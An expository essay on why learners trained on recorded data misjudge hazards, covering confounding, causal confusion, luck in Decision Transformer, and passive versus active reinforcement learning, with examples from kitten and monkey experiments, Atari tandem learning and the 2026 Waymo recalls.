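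Ice misleads the learner only because drivers respond to it. If they had slowed down on the same share of icy and dry trips, the record would have shown the correct rates of 0.88% and 4.4%. Attentive drivers have fewer accidents but make the record more misleading.

Confounding can also hide a real danger. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which many doctors prescribed partly to prevent heart disease. In an observational study, women who took the hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. But in a parallel randomised clinical trial, the hormone group had so much more heart disease that the organisers stopped that part of the trial early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

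### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can mistake the cause of a behaviour even when the true cause is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One sees only the road and drives well. The other also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light is a very good clue to whether the driver is braking in the current frame, and this network learns to brake only when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked yet, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

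Causal confusion occurs when an imitator mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. For example, an imitator that watches a driver brake for a hazard may conclude that the brake light caused the braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats causal confusion as a special case of confounding. In the driving example, the hazard is the common cause of the braking and the light.

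Ordinary tests on held-out data do not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there too. In experiments on five simple control tasks and video games, de Haan and colleagues also showed some learners the expert's previous action. The learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, learners with the extra information predicted more accurately but played worse. The study also cites an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which a policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that could not. When driving, the policy that saw the path averaged 6.5 collisions and the other averaged 3.4, although the results varied widely.

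A test with a real robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows how causal confusion can lead to an accident. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls tended to occur with a white background. When the background was white, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even if there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in only 44% of attempts. A diagnostic method that compared failed states with successful ones wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book. Another method traced them to the demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background, and rebalancing the data accordingly raised the success rate to 84%.

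Robots that can see their own past face a similar problem. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password, which required it to track how many buttons it had pressed. When they trained the network to report that number, its reports became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations contained too few of the histories a robot produces when it makes and corrects mistakes. Their method shows the network only a few key images, such as the one from when the robot pressed a button. On four real tasks, its success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

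More varied data can correct these errors because the brake light and the pedestrian are both visible. A few demonstrations with a broken brake light would show that the driver brakes for the pedestrian rather than the light. The error about ice would remain however varied the driving was, because the camera cannot detect ice.

### Crediting an action with good luck

A learner can make a related mistake if it selects recorded runs by how they ended. Decision Transformer, a popular offline method, learns which actions people took in runs that earned a given total reward. The user then requests a high total to get good behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling example to explain how this can go badly wrong when outcomes depend on chance.

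Suppose the record contains equal numbers of runs with each of three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The remaining gamble never pays exactly 1. Of the runs that paid 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble, so a policy that copies them earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

The selected runs leave out the gamblers who lost, and even an infinitely long record would give the same result. Here the missing information did not influence the action, since the gamblers didn't know how the bet would turn out. The learner creates the false link by looking only at the winners.

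In one experiment by Villaflor and colleagues, a simulated car follows another, which brakes hard at the last possible moment in half of the trials and speeds up in the others. When they asked Decision Transformer for the highest reward in the data, its car crashed every time the leading car braked. The highest rewards had come from runs in which a driver followed closely and the other car happened to speed up. Requesting a lower reward prevented the crashes but wasted opportunities to drive faster. CDT, one of the methods in the DSRL comparison, also works by requesting a total reward and cost, so it can make the same error wherever chance affects the outcome.

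Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way reliably achieves the requested outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't help predict what the environment does next. Knowing that a bet won does help predict this, so the condition fails in gambling. Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into groups whose labels don't help predict the environment, for example by grouping all runs with the same gamble. It then labels each run with its group's average reward, so lucky and unlucky runs in a group get the same label. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, ESPER raised the score from about 0 to 1 in the gambling example and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. Conservative Q-learning, which also estimates averages, scored 1 in the gambling example and 0.70 in 2048.

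### Recording the cause or hiding it from the driver

The most direct remedy for confounding is to record the missing variable. If the vans had sensors that detected ice, the learner could fill in the first column of the table and repeat the calculation above. This works only if no other hidden cause matters, such as tiredness, which might also make drivers slow down. Kallus and Zhou stress that data cannot verify this assumption, because no record shows what would have happened if the same driver had chosen differently on the same trip.

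If nobody can measure the ice, related measurements such as air temperature may help. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes methods that use such proxies to estimate the effect of an action. The proxies must contain information about the hidden cause, so choosing them again requires knowing roughly what that cause is.

A designer who controls the demonstrator can instead remove its access to information the learner lacks. In the CARLA driving simulator, learners commonly imitate a program with access to the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. The program may brake for a pedestrian the learner cannot see, which makes the braking look unprovoked. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed the program to ignore road users outside the learner's view. The program also drove more slowly in the dark and kept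 larger safety margins, because the learner's estimates of speed and distance are less precise.

The program drove about as well as before, but its students improved. On a benchmark of routes about 2 kilometres long, their average driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other faults, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On a benchmark of much shorter routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The researchers made several changes at once, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of hidden causes alone. The approach also suits simulators better than real roads, because preventing human drivers from seeing ice would make their record more useful but cause 4.4% of their fast trips to end in a crash.

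### Limits on how strong the hidden cause can be

Even without identifying the hidden cause, a learner can calculate the lowest and highest crash risks compatible with the record. Slow trips that ended in a crash made up 0.728% of all trips. On another 74% of trips, drivers did not slow down, and anywhere from none to all of those trips might have ended in a crash if they had. P(crash | do(slow)) therefore lies between 0.7% and 74.7%. The same reasoning puts P(crash | do(fast)) between 0.8% and 26.8%. Each range contains the true value, but the two overlap too much to show which speed is safer.

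A learner that minimizes the worst case would drive fast, since 26.8% is less than 74.7%. Driving fast has the narrower range only because drivers did it more often. Causal-DQN, a method from *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), uses this kind of worst-case bound and also favors common actions. For each action, it adds the recorded result, weighted by how often the demonstrator took that action, to the worst possible result, weighted by how often the demonstrator did something else.

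The method nevertheless did very well on 12 Atari games, in which the learner watched a skilled player but could see only part of the screen. In Pong, the opponent was hidden from the learner. The player tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04, while two standard learners trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.1. Causal-DQN probably did well because a skilled player's most common action, such as moving towards the ball, was usually also a good one for someone who could not see the rest of the screen. On the roads in our example, however, the most common action is to drive fast, which is the wrong choice for a robot that cannot see ice.

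Narrower ranges require an assumption about how strongly the hidden cause influences people's choices. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a common version, the marginal sensitivity model. It compares the odds of an action when we know the hidden cause u with the odds when we know only the recorded state s:

1/Γ ≤ odds(action | s, u) / odds(action | s) ≤ Γ.

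If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence. In our example, the odds of slowing down are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, overall and 0.9/0.1, or 9, on ice. The ratio is about 26, so Γ must be at least that large to allow for the true odds on ice.

An analyst who doesn't know about the ice might choose a much smaller number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study of sepsis treatment that chose a limit between 1.4 and 2.5. Its recommendations shifted from giving large amounts of fluid towards drugs that raise blood pressure, in line with earlier clinical evidence. But suppose our analyst also picks 2.5. The model then implies that the trips on which drivers did not slow down would have had a crash rate of at least 2.8%/2.5, or 1.12%, if they had slowed. This gives

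P(crash | do(slow)) ≥ 0.26 × 2.8% + 0.74 × 1.12% ≈ 1.56%.

By similar reasoning, P(crash | do(fast)) is at most 1.43%. The analysis would therefore support the wrong answer while appearing to allow for hidden causes. The ranges overlap only when Γ reaches about 2.7. With Γ at 26, they contain the true values but are again too wide to be of much use, at 0.8% to 55% for slowing down and 0.8% to 7.7% for driving fast.

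The decision then depends on what the learner does when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider two aims: achieving the best worst-case result and achieving the best worst-case improvement over an existing policy. With Γ at 26, the first aim still favours driving fast. Under the second, a robot would keep its existing rule, whether that was to slow down or to drive fast, because the record can't guarantee that switching would be better. Kallus and Zhou also aim to improve on a baseline. In a partly simulated case study based on the hormone data, they found that their method could do this, whereas learning that ignored confounding caused harm.

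### Natural experiments and small trials

Sometimes an unrelated event changes people's actions and so provides the comparison that the ordinary record lacks. Suppose a software fault keeps half of the vans at the slow speed for a season, whatever the road. These vans crash on 0.88% of trips and the others on 1.49%. The fault changed the speed on the 74% of trips that drivers would otherwise have made fast. On those trips, slowing down therefore reduced the crash rate by

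(1.49 − 0.88)/0.74 ≈ 0.82 percentage points,

from 1.03% to 0.21%. The learner can calculate this without knowing that ice exists.

Economists call an event like this fault an instrument. It must change the action, be unrelated to the hidden cause and affect the outcome only through the action. If the company had deliberately limited the vans on mountain routes, the limited vans would have met more ice and the comparison would be misleading. If drivers frustrated by the fault took more risks at junctions, the comparison would mix the effect of those risks with the effect of speed. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to imitation when a hidden cause influences actions over several time steps. Its method first tests whether a candidate is a valid instrument, then uses it to learn a policy. But a careful driver's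 log may contain no event that meets these conditions.

A deliberate trial needs fewer assumptions. The fleet's owner could toss a coin to choose the speed on each of 600 trips. With about 300 trips at each speed, we would expect three crashes among the slow trips and 13 among the fast ones. The trial would probably reveal the effect of speed on crashes, which 100,000 ordinary trips cannot, but it would involve about 16 crashes.

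Very few trials may be enough to resolve causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues trained a network on random selections of the input variables, so that it contained a policy for every possible set of causes. One of these policies might respond to the pedestrian but ignore the brake light. They then ran some of the policies, used the total rewards to judge which variables were useful, and kept the best selection. With 30 variables there are about a billion selections, but treating each variable's contribution as independent made the search manageable. After tens of attempts on two simple control tasks, the method performed nearly as well as a learner that wasn't given the misleading information. It worked less well when each input mixed several causes, as the individual numbers in an image encoding often do.

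An alternative is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. This was less effective than running the policies and failed on the Atari games. It also still requires some trials, because the method finds those situations by letting the policies act.

### Learning how to experiment from a record

An agent might overcome confounding without outside help if it could learn from records how to do its own experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show that this is possible. They point out that passively received data need not be purely observational. Someone who reads a scientific paper did not do the experiment, but can still learn what happened when the scientists set the variables themselves.

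The main test used a system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern and strength of the influences changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to set variables to −4 or 4 and watch the effects. It then had to make one of the variables as large as possible.

The agent learned only by imitating recorded episodes. In each recording, an expert program set every variable once to find out what influenced what, then took the best action for the goal. The recordings covered 1,277 patterns of influence. Variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, though a common cause could still make them correlated. In the tests, D was the most important influence on E, or lay on the path from that influence to E. An agent that had only memorised the recorded influences would not use D to increase E.

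The agents earned close to the maximum reward on these new patterns. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agents' choices with four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the target. The agents matched the expert's choices much more often than they matched any of these rules. In a version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agents learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations missing from the recordings.

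A more complex test used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but which feature counted was hidden. Before the final choice, it could experiment by using a magic wand to change one object, for example by giving it a unique shape, and seeing whether choosing a unique object earned a reward. Agents that learned from recordings could do these experiments with new combinations of features and in a harder arrangement of objects. They learned much better if they also had to predict written explanations, such as one saying that shape mattered.

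Explanations could resolve even perfect confounding. In another set of recordings, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When the researchers later separated the features, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The researchers also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four written examples of the game in which only two of the features ever mattered. The model could find out by experiment that the third feature mattered in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

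These results show that an agent trained on recordings can do more than repeat the causal links it has seen. However, the recordings were unusually informative because the expert set every variable according to a fixed routine, so no hidden cause influenced its experiments. A van driver, by contrast, slows down because of the ice. The agents also needed varied recordings. They did less well on new patterns of influence when trained on 428 patterns instead of 1,277, and poorly when trained on 195.

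The explanations were also always correct, because the program that ran the game wrote them. The agents followed whichever feature was named in the explanations, so they would presumably have followed false ones too. In the road example, a note from each driver about the surface would fill in the missing column of the table, but an accident report that blamed the driver's speed and omitted the ice would leave that column blank.

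Explanations of real accidents may also change what a model says without helping it find the cause. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small vision-language models on accident videos. One version of each model had to explain which cause, if absent, would have prevented the accident, and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. This generally made the models more cautious. In driving videos without accidents, versions of one model that were trained with explanations chose to stop or slow down 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for versions trained without them.

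Oh and Lee then hid parts of the accident videos. People changed their decisions most often when the hidden part was the object that caused the accident. The model trained with explanations changed its decision about equally often whatever was hidden: 52% of the time for the cause, 55% for an irrelevant object and 52% for part of the background. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The models tested also could not experiment, unlike Lampinen and colleagues' agents.

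### When the experiment is the dangerous act

In one test, Lampinen and colleagues removed the chance to experiment and let the agents watch the variables change by themselves instead. The agents performed far worse, even on the kinds of system in the recordings. An agent can therefore learn from a record how to investigate a new situation, but it still has to intervene to find out how that situation works.

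In these tests, no intervention did any damage. The agent could set a variable to the wrong value during the experimental phase without penalty, and it could always continue. A robot on the loading dock that copied the expert's routine of trying everything once would have to drive over the edge. On the roads, it would have to drive fast to learn what driving fast does, and on ice one in five fast trips ends in a crash.

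The test with ten variables suggests that an agent could learn to skip dangerous experiments if a signal marked them. But someone would have to know which experiments to mark, and the agent would learn nothing about the effects of the actions it skipped. For example, if D were marked as dangerous, the agent could not find out by experiment whether D influences E.

Some hazards have a harmless version that is just as informative. A driver or robot can brake a van gently at walking pace on an empty stretch of road to find out whether its wheels slip. Slipping shows that the road is icy and that the van should slow down. The test works because gentle and hard braking both depend on the grip between the tyres and the road. Other hazards have no such test. A robot can safely let a porcelain cup drop by a millimetre, but it learns almost nothing about what would happen if the cup fell onto a stone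 floor.

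## How much firsthand experience adds

An agent that acts can collect data that the record lacks. It also finds out when its estimates are wrong by acting on them and seeing what happens. To separate these benefits, researchers have given two learners the same data and let only one act.

### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel that held two at a time. One kitten walked, and a linkage carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a floor just beneath one half and an apparent drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign that they could.

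Besides lacking control, the riding kittens saw images without making the movements that produced them, like a model trained on unlabelled video. The walking kittens could connect each change in their view with a movement of their own legs. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) discusses the possibility that both groups saw the drop equally well, but the riders had not yet learned how to move in response.

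Follow-up experiments supported Held's view that self-produced movement matters. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes one in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kitten passed the cliff test and stretched out its paws towards an approaching surface when using the "walking" eye, but failed both tests with the other eye, so riding had not simply made it timid.

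Experiments with people suggest that the type of movement matters too. Held's team gave people prism glasses that shifted their view to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those who rode in a wheelchair did not, even if they controlled it themselves. People seemed to need experience of the action they would later perform.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results, especially the kitten result. One team suspected that the kittens that rode instead of walking had paid less attention to their surroundings. It gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads. None of these kittens could walk during the sessions, but they passed the cliff test. Kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them failed. So walking is not essential for learning to recognise a drop. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin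 point out, all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so none was completely passive.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the effect of controlling one's own movement in a test with 35 pairs of people. Both members of a pair held sensors that were fixed to the same sliding bar and vibrated according to the distance of nearby objects. One person moved the bar and the other went along with it, then both judged which of two objects was wider. They found no evidence that moving the bar oneself helped. But the participants were adults with years of experience of their own movements, and several said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space.

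### Fear learned from video

Watching may be enough when the learner already knows how to move and only needs to learn what to avoid. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested this with 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never encountered snakes. They filmed two other monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the film so that the same reactions appeared to be directed at either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Each observer watched one version over 12 sessions.

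Before and after the sessions, an observer monkey had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers in an open box to get a treat. Monkeys that had watched the snake version became much slower to reach over the snake and showed more signs of fear, such as retreating or grimacing. Those that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as readily as before. A second experiment with 20 monkeys replaced the snake with a toy crocodile and the flowers with a toy rabbit, and the results followed the same pattern.

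The monkeys could learn about flowers in other ways. In a companion study, they learned at similar rates whether flowers or snakes signalled a food reward. By contrast, Mineka and Cook found significant fear of snakes after only one session of observation.

A likely explanation is that the observers already had some of the knowledge. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that animals evolved a specialised system for learning to fear things that threatened their ancestors. If so, the monkeys could learn from video alone because they had inherited most of what they needed from earlier generations. Cook and Mineka acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that snakes preyed on these monkeys' ancestors, and even less for crocodiles. Their experiments also did not show which features make an object easy to fear.

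A built-in tendency of this kind can also keep observers from learning about real hazards. If the flowers had been poisonous, the observers would have missed the warning. Cook and Mineka note that people often fear snakes and heights but seldom electrical outlets, which may be at least as likely to hurt them. A robot's designers can choose what it knows in advance, for example by starting from a model trained on text and images, but the robot will still learn about some dangers more easily than others.

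The monkeys' fear was also mistaken, because a rubber snake is harmless, but an observer that always keeps its distance will not discover this. In the researchers' earlier experiments, such fears lasted at least three months. One of the two monkeys in the film had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey, so a fear can spread among animals that have never been bitten.

### Two learners and one stream of data

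Unlike the kitten that rode in the carousel, a computer program can receive another learner's actions as well as its observations. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) uses this in a version of the carousel experiment called tandem learning. An active learner plays an Atari video game and trains on its own play. A passive learner of the same design, but with different random starting weights, trains on the same data in the same order, including the actions and rewards. The passive learner plays only in separate test games and does not learn from them.

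The researchers trained pairs of learners on 57 games, for up to 200 million steps each. The passive learner generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for its active partner. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive learner greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew during training.

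Fujimoto and colleagues had seen a similar gap in their work on extrapolation error. Many researchers suspected bootstrapping, in which a network trains towards targets that contain its own estimates:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γQ̄(s′, a*).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action the learner currently prefers in s′, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. An overestimate for s′ therefore also raises the target for s.

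Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation by training the passive learner towards the same targets, in the same order, from which the active learner had learned to play well. This stopped the overestimation but only slightly narrowed the gap in performance. The passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong, which has only three actions and many moments when the choice between them hardly matters.

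In another test, the researchers trained an active learner, copied it exactly, and stopped the original from learning any more. The original kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the record of its play. Although the copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy learned to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, without bootstrapping. Its predictions were good for the usual actions but sometimes much too high for unusual ones.

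Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but is not their root cause. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to combining a neural network, which extends patterns beyond its data, with a record that has too few examples of the less common actions. The results of several other changes to the experiment fit this explanation.

| Change | Effect on the passive learner |
|---|---|
| More training on the same data | Performance gets worse |
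| The active learner takes random actions more often | The gap narrows |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one | Little effect |
| The passive learner draws on a longer stretch of past play | It falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
| Wider networks, on simple control tasks | The gap tends to narrow |
| The learners share all but the last layer of the network, which the passive one trains itself | It does as well as the active learner |

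Suppose a game has ten actions, and the active learner takes its preferred one except on 1% of steps, when it picks at random. The passive learner learns from the same data. Each of the other nine actions makes up 0.1% of that data. If the active learner overestimates one of the nine enough to prefer it, that action will soon make up about 99% of the new data, which will correct the mistake. If the passive learner overestimates a different one, that action's share stays at 0.1%, because the active learner's preferences determine which actions are taken.

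### How much of its own data a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues then let both learners play and mixed some of the second learner's own play into its training data. The gap between the learners shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of that data came from the second learner's own play, and it disappeared when half did.

These percentages are shares of each training batch. The second learner kept playing to supply its part of the mixture, so the percentages can understate how much experience it needed. The experiment does not show that a robot could manage with a tenth of the usual practice. A learner may also need its own data throughout training, because its mistakes change as it learns.

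Mistakes in Atari are harmless, but if a robot on the loading dock overestimates how safe it is to swerve at the edge, it gets the data to correct that estimate by swerving and falling. A passive learner would have better data if the drivers took more random actions, but some of those actions would also send vehicles over the edge.

The passive learner in these tests also had no safeguard against extrapolation errors. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data unless the method has strong constraints or built-in assumptions. BCQ and CQL, which already existed, have such constraints, and later methods applied them to safety. FISOR, for example, learns its hazard values only from recorded actions and stayed within every cost limit in the DSRL comparison described earlier. The tandem experiments therefore show what happens when a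 passive learner relies on its own scores for rare actions, which most current offline methods are designed to prevent.

These protections replace only part of what firsthand experience provides. They keep a learner away from actions that seem better than they are, without any trials, but good actions that rarely appear in the record remain untested.

The size of the record also matters. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which offline learners did well after training on all 200 million steps of another agent's play. Their own passive learner normally drew on only the latest million steps at any time. The full record contains play from many stages of the other agent's training, including actions it later abandoned, which in the case of hazards would often be the ones that caused accidents.

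### The cost of a fixed plan

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most promising results with offline methods came from logs recorded by a slightly random version of a nearly optimal policy. They ask how much data a learner would need without that advantage. In their setting, someone chooses the behaviour policy before knowing anything about the environment and can't change it as data come in. They prove that in the worst case, even with the best such policy, the number of recorded runs must be at least proportional to

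A^min(S − 1, H)/ε².

A is the number of actions, S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in a run, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. With four actions, ten steps and at least 11 states, the first part is 4¹⁰, or about a million. An allowed shortfall of 0.1 multiplies this by 100.

The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. In an example with ten doors in a row, each door has four buttons. One button opens the door and the others end the attempt. The only reward is behind the last door. A behaviour policy that doesn't know the combination can do no better than press buttons at random, so it gets through all ten doors on average once in 1,048,576 runs. The factor 1/ε² arises because the reward is noisy, so the learner needs several successful runs to tell a small reward from none.

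An active learner can solve the same lock quickly because it remembers which button opened the first door and presses that button again to reach the second. It presses at most three wrong buttons per door, so it knows the whole combination after at most 30 failed runs. It can then repeat the successful run to average out the noise.

Combining parts of different runs, which often helps a passive learner, doesn't help here because nobody can try the tenth door without first opening the other nine. For a policy that uses the correct combination, the coverage coefficient of a random log is about a million at the last door. Pessimism doesn't help in this worst case either. Xiao and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method and one that uses the recorded averages without adjustment both need the number of runs in the formula, apart from some smaller factors.

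The theorem is about the number of runs, not the number of accidents. If every wrong button caused a crash, the active learner would crash up to 30 times, and the random log would contain about a million crashes for each success. The only way to avoid new crashes would then be to learn from someone who already knows the combination.

### Why most records are better than the worst case

Drivers on a loading dock already know a good deal about the dock before the recording starts. If someone who knows the combination opens the doors, a single run shows all ten correct buttons. A learner that only has to match the drivers can therefore learn from far less data than the theorem suggests.

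Improving on a good behaviour policy can still be hard. Xiao and colleagues prove that the same exponential bound applies when the behaviour policy is within 2ε of the best and the learner wants to get within ε. The remaining improvement may depend on an exact sequence of actions that the behaviour policy never completes. On the dock, a robot might learn the drivers' usual braking from a modest log, but it could need an enormous log to find an escape from a slide that requires ten exact movements. This is another reason to be careful about calling a state infeasible because every recorded driver fell from it.

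Many real problems also have structure that a combination lock lacks. Finding the right button for one door doesn't help a learner find the right button for the next, but braking in the middle of the platform helps it predict how braking will work near the edge. If the floor is uniform, a learner that knows the formula for stopping distance needs to estimate only one number, its maximum deceleration.

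The theorem partly reflects this. Xiao and colleagues show that if the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, d replaces S in the bound. With three features and four actions, the exponential part falls from about a million to 4², or 16. A low bound does not guarantee that a small log is enough, but it removes this reason for needing a huge one. More generally, they find that the problem is manageable if either the number of states or the length of the runs is fixed at a modest size.

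### Small doses of experience

A robot can learn most of what it needs from a log, then use a few trials of its own to fill specific gaps. In the brake-or-swerve example, the log of 1,000 approaches contained only ten swerves, so the upper bound on the crash rate for swerving was 26%. If the robot swerved 100 times without a crash, the bound would drop to about 3%. The drivers swerved only once in 100 approaches, so getting the same information from them would take 10,000 approaches.

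The trials can use a painted line in the middle of the platform instead of the edge, as long as the floor has the same grip, and count each crossing as a fall. If the true fall rate is 10%, the robot would cross the line about once in ten swerves, and its operators could end the trial after the first few crossings, with no damage done. This works because someone knows that grip is what matters and can reproduce it in a safe place.

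In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose a more general way to gather useful experience. They note that pessimism makes a policy safer at first but also keeps it from collecting new data. Their method trains a policy in a simulator to spend some of its time near the edge of coverage, where the simulator becomes less reliable. Engineers can test the policy beforehand because it stays fixed while the robot works, and they can use the data it collects for the next round of offline training.

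The method needs a function U(s) that estimates how unreliable the simulator is in state s. The designer picks a middle level, U_mid, where data are informative but the robot should still be able to recover. For a step Δ from state s, the extra reward is

tanh(U_mid − U) × (∇U · Δ) + (1 − |tanh(U_mid − U)|) × (W∇U · Δ).

∇U points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest, and on a flat map W rotates it by 90 degrees. The dot products measure how far the step goes in each direction. With U_mid = 0.5, a robot in a familiar place where U is 0.2 gets a weight of about +0.29 for moving towards higher uncertainty. Where U is 0.8, the weight is about −0.29, so the reward favours turning back. At exactly 0.5 the weight is zero, and the robot earns the extra reward only by moving along the boundary.

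The robot needs a reward for moving along the boundary because a simpler reward for being there makes it stop at one spot. In a simulated test, a point had to reach a goal on a flat map with uncertain regions. With the simpler reward, it went almost directly to the goal and visited only one uncertain region on the way. With the reward for movement, it circled the boundary for most of the available time, then went to the goal. When the researchers removed the goal to study exploration alone, the point kept circling and rarely entered the unsafe area.

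This is an early test of the idea. The researchers wrote the uncertainty map by hand, but a robot would have to estimate it from data. Their analysis assumes that U never understates the simulator's error, which common methods of estimating uncertainty don't guarantee. In spaces with more than two dimensions, the robot can move along the boundary in many ways and might keep repeating one small loop.

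Uncertainty is also not the same as danger. Careful drivers stay away from the edge of the dock, so the boundary of the area their log covers runs alongside the drop. If they seldom came closer than half a metre, a robot that patrols that boundary at 1 metre per second on the wet floor has no room to stop. It would also need a hazard critic or a rule about the dock edge, and the drivers' log alone can't supply either.

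### What deployment still reveals

Some gaps become apparent only when a system is in use. Waymo had nearly 200 million autonomous miles of experience and a world model that can generate flooded streets, but in 2026 it still recalled its robotaxis over their behaviour on flooded roads and in closed construction zones. It owns all the affected cars, so it could carry out the recalls by changing their software and operating limits.

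*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads, where entering deep water can cause a loss of control.

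The car detected the hazard but only slowed down, which was not enough. More pictures of flooded streets would not necessarily have corrected that response. On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when all the affected cars could drive if flooding was likely. One car's firsthand experience thus changed the behaviour of thousands of others that had never encountered the flood. The restrictions kept the cars away from the hazard but did not improve how they handled it, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

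Lessons from the construction zones spread less smoothly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone on April 11. Five more did so on April 19, the day before the company's safety committee began reviewing the events. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how the cars responded to closures.

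On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes and entered active construction zones. According to the notice, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The changes made after Phoenix had not prevented this different version of the problem.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. By June 29, every car that could drive without a person had new software that recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. The cars now also slow down even when they detect only a possible construction zone.
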